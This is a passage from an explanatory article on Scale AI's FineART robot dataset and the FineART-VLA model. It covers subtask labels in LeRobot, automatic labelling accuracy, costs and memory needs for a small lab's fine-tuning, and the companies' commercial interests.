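| 34.8 | pick up the pink donut |

To find the active subtask at time *t*, the program takes the latest entry that has already started:

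$$u(t) = u_k, \quad k = \max\{i : t_i \leq t\}$$

Suppose the training program draws frame 900. At 30 frames a second, that is the 30-second mark. The latest entry above to have started by then begins at 26.4 seconds, so the robot is placing the bread. In LeRobot, `active_at(t, style=subtask)` does this lookup. `nth_next` finds the following entry, which starts at 34.8 seconds, so the current step has 4.8 seconds left.

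Every frame of an episode has the same full list of entries, so the program can look up the subtask for a random frame without opening another file. The file format stores the repeated list only once. According to Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline*, the documentation for its labelling tool, the list takes up at most tens of kilobytes per episode.

A separate configuration file, called a recipe, determines what the model learns from these entries. One recipe can train the model to predict the subtask, and another can put the subtask in the prompt and train the model to predict the movement. LeRobot can mix recipes in fixed proportions, so a user could set up FineART-VLA's split of 30% subtask samples and 70% movement samples.

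Others can also use recipes to test ideas that Choghari and colleagues did not. FineART-VLA has no record of the steps it has completed, but the labels contain that history. A recipe could use `nth_prev`, which finds earlier entries, to add the last few subtasks to the prompt. This would require new training but no new labels. On the robot, the model would have to rely on its own record of what it had done, which could be wrong if a step failed.

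### Preparing new recordings

The announcement by Choghari and colleagues lists three steps for getting started: loading FineART, labeling your own episodes with the `lerobot-annotate` command, and fine-tuning FineART-VLA on them with `lerobot-train`. Labeling is necessary because FineART-VLA learned its movements from subtask text rather than whole-task instructions.

People labeled FineART, but `lerobot-annotate` uses a vision-language model, by default the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The tool samples two frames per second from one camera and arranges them in grids, with the time printed on each frame. The model first describes what the frames show, without inferring the purpose, then uses that description to divide the episode into subtasks. Finally, the tool closes any gaps so that every frame has exactly one subtask.

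The default settings suit short episodes, as Hugging Face notes. Anyone labelling recordings like FineART's would need to change several of them:

| Setting | Default | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum subtasks per episode | 8 | FineART episodes average about 13 |
| Camera | First one in the dataset | Another view may show the grippers better |
| Questions about the picture | On, one round per second | FineART-VLA's training did not use them |
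| Upload of the result | Off | A job on a rented machine discards its output unless the user turns this on |
| Time limit for a rented machine | 2 hours | Large datasets take longer |

Turning off the picture questions saves the most computation. For a 30-second episode, they account for about 30 of the roughly 50 requests to the model.

Long episodes are another difficulty because the model can process only 60 frames, or 30 seconds of video, at once. The tool would divide an average FineART episode into six windows. A step that crosses from one window to the next would appear only partly in each, which may cause extra errors there.

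The tool checks only the format of its output before saving it, for example that each event falls on a real frame. It doesn't compare the descriptions with the video, so a well-formatted label that names the wrong object would pass. Users can label a few episodes and watch them in the viewer before paying to label the rest.

### Are automatic labels good enough?

In Hugging Face's test against 743 human-labelled segments, the tool scored only 0.121 when a segment had to match in both timing and description. That would mean about 90 correct segments if the tool produced as many as the human annotators did.

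Hugging Face calls this an encouraging first result, "roughly 1.8×" an open baseline of 0.110, but 0.121 is only 1.1 times 0.110. The tool's score on timing alone, 0.197, is about 1.8 times that baseline. Either the baseline figure refers to timing, or the improvement is much smaller than Hugging Face suggests.

The test probably also suited the tool. On the page for the test data, Macrodata Labs' *WGO Bench* defines a segment as a completed event with a visible result, such as picking up or opening something. Hugging Face used a similar rule and took parts of its method from Macrodata Labs. Macrodata Labs builds automated labelling systems for robotics companies, so it too has a commercial interest in how people measure this work.

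Scale AI had run its own experiments five months before announcing FineART. *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of ways to describe videos of hands handling objects. The best produced acceptable descriptions 63.7% of the time. Raw video worked worst, and close-up collages of the hands before, during and after an action helped more than elaborate prompts. The score is close to the 61% agreement on descriptions in Hugging Face's test, but the two tests used different videos and standards.

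An error rate of more than a third is a good reason to have people label a dataset meant for general use. Hugging Face itself warns that untrustworthy labels are worse than none, because a model will learn from them. But neither company has reported training the same policy on both kinds of labels, so it's unclear how much the errors would reduce a robot's success rate. A policy might still work if it was trained on boundaries that are a second off, but not if the labels named the wrong donut.

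FineART makes it easy to test whether automatic labels can replace human ones. Running the automatic labeling tool on 1,000 FineART episodes would cost about $60 at Hugging Face's quoted rate, and the human labels already exist. Researchers could then fine-tune two copies of a model on the same recordings, one with each set of labels, and compare them on a robot. If the automatic labels did nearly as well, there would be much less reason to pay people to write them.

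A small lab can avoid much of the problem by correcting the labels by hand. If each short episode took three minutes, correcting 125 of them would take about six hours. The corrected labels should also match the wording of FineART's, so "pick up the blue cup" is probably safer than "grasp the container".

### What does a small laboratory need?

The YAM results give a realistic starting point: five tasks, 25 episodes of each, and 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. If each episode lasts 30 seconds, the project would require roughly the following:

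| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Two-armed YAM station | 1 | $8,000 |
| Recording, with 30 seconds to reset the table | 125 episodes, about 2 hours | Staff time |
| Automatic labelling | 125 episodes | $1.50 |
| Correcting the labels | About 6 hours | Staff time |
| Fine-tuning | 22 GPU-hours | $67 |
| Testing, at 2 minutes per trial | 125 trials, about 4 hours | Staff time |

The fine-tuning estimate is based on the original training run. If 300,000 steps took a week on eight H100s, then 5,000 steps at the same speed and batch size would take about 2.8 hours on those eight GPUs, or most of a day on one. The price is calculated at $3 per GPU-hour. Labelling could cost a little more than the table shows, because starting the machine and loading the model take up much of a small job's running time.

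Memory is a tighter limit than price. Training needs space for each weight, its gradient and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. With 2.3 billion weights and two bytes per number, this comes to about 18 gigabytes, before counting the image encoder and the intermediate results for each picture. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes would probably run short of memory, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

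Choghari and colleagues describe an option that could reduce this. If knowledge insulation is on and training uses only the continuous-movement loss, the software can skip the gradient calculation for the backbone. Only the 300-million-parameter action expert would then learn, which would cut the 18 gigabytes to about 6. The model would keep its ability to write subtasks but could not learn new ones. The frozen backbone in Driess and colleagues' test failed completely, but FineART-VLA's backbone has already had robot training. The paper does not report whether the option works for fine-tuning on a new robot.

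Smaller models need much less equipment. Hugging Face says that fine-tuning SmolVLA, a LeRobot model with 450 million parameters, for 20,000 steps takes about four hours on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. Arm's tutorial *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark* shows how to fine-tune the model on a desktop computer, using a low-cost robot arm and two cameras. A smaller model may be the better choice for a laboratory that needs a robot to do one simple task.

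The laboratory's results depend heavily on the tasks. FineART-VLA completed about a quarter of its trials on YAM with 25 episodes per task, whereas Cowling's π0.5 models, which had no FineART data, put a ball in a basket about 65% of the time. The robots and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that FineART is a disadvantage. Still, a user with an easy task may get good results without it, and one with five varied tasks should plan for more data, longer training or both.

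After fine-tuning, faults are easier to find if a person types the subtasks at first. If the robot fails even with the correct instruction, it needs more practice at that movement. If it fails only when it has to choose the subtasks itself, the problem is in the planning.

### What does Scale AI gain?

Scale AI argues in the announcement that robots need high-quality, varied data and that volume alone won't be enough. The company sells this kind of data. The announcement also gives a contact address for readers who need "larger-scale and higher-quality annotations" than the free labelling tool provides.

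The free tool and the paid service therefore complement each other. FineART-VLA needs subtask labels for every new robot, the free tool makes many mistakes, and Scale AI has just published half a million labels that show what its staff can do. Scale AI also helped improve the tool. Hugging Face acknowledges that the tool's method of showing a model grids of frames builds partly on the company's captioning research. If more developers adopt models that need step-by-step labels, demand for both the tool and the service should grow.

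Automation could eventually reduce that demand, and Scale AI is studying it too. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, experimented with using a vision-language model to check video clips, and got good results when the model only had to flag a specific visible camera fault for human reviewers. Choghari and colleagues call automatic labelling a promising direction as FineART grows. A company that combines human annotators with such tools could lower its costs while still charging for reliability.

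Hugging Face benefits more directly. It hosts the dataset and the model, and with one extra setting, users can run `lerobot-annotate` on GPUs rented from Hugging Face. They can also run it on their own machines.

The data remains just as useful to researchers. FineART and ABC-130K, which XDOF released in June, together contain about 5,300 hours of open recordings of two-armed robots, of which nearly 3,300 have subtask labels. Few university laboratories could pay for that much teleoperation. A start-up can also train on both datasets without buying anything from either company.

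The commercial interest matters more for the evaluation, because the team that made FineART also chose the tasks, ran the 3,400 trials and scored them. Its paper does include unfavourable results, such as the failure on the breakfast task without human guidance and the ABC model's better scores with little fine-tuning data. The announcement omits both, so a customer who reads only the announcement gets a more favourable picture.

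### How could outsiders check the results?

The announcement links to one trained model. Outsiders can test it, but they would need the other models to repeat the comparison between training with and without subtask labels. Training one of those from scratch would cost about $4,000 in computing time, and running it on the original type of robot would require a $24,000 kit.

A laboratory could run a cheaper check on a robot it already owns. It could fine-tune π0.5 and FineART-VLA on the same new recordings, then test both without telling the person scoring the trials which model was running. Fine-tuning both models would cost about $130, or about $1,300 if extended to 50,000 steps. This would test the claim most useful to other laboratories, that FineART reduces the number of demonstrations they need. The test would be more informative on a robot that differs from both ALOHA and YAM.

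Early public interest was modest, with 20 likes and three discussion threads on the dataset page by Choghari and colleagues soon after the release. These counts are a poor guide to how many people downloaded the data, and a laboratory that began recording its own demonstrations after the October announcement would have had only a few weeks to train and test a model.
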